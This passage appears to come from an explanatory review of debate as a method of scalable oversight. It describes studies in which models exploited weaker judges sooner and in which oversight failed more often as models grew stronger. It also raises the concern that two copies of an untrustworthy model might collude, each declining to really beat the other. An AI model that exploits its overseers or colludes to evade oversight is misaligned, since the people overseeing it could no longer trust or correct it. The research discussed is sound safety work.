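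The drop in accuracy may only mean that the judge makes more random mistakes, while honest arguments still win more often than false ones. But if false arguments have started to win more often, training would amplify them. Recchia and colleagues argue that marked errors can distinguish these cases by showing whether the winning debaters found real flaws.

Oversight also tends to work less well when the judge is much weaker than the model. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that the model exploited a weaker judge sooner, but that an extra round of debate could make up for this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examined larger gaps in four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger model. Debate did best of the four, according to Elasky and colleagues, but every method failed more often as the overseen model grew stronger. The debate results depend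 on both debaters really trying to beat each other, which two copies of the same untrustworthy model might not do.
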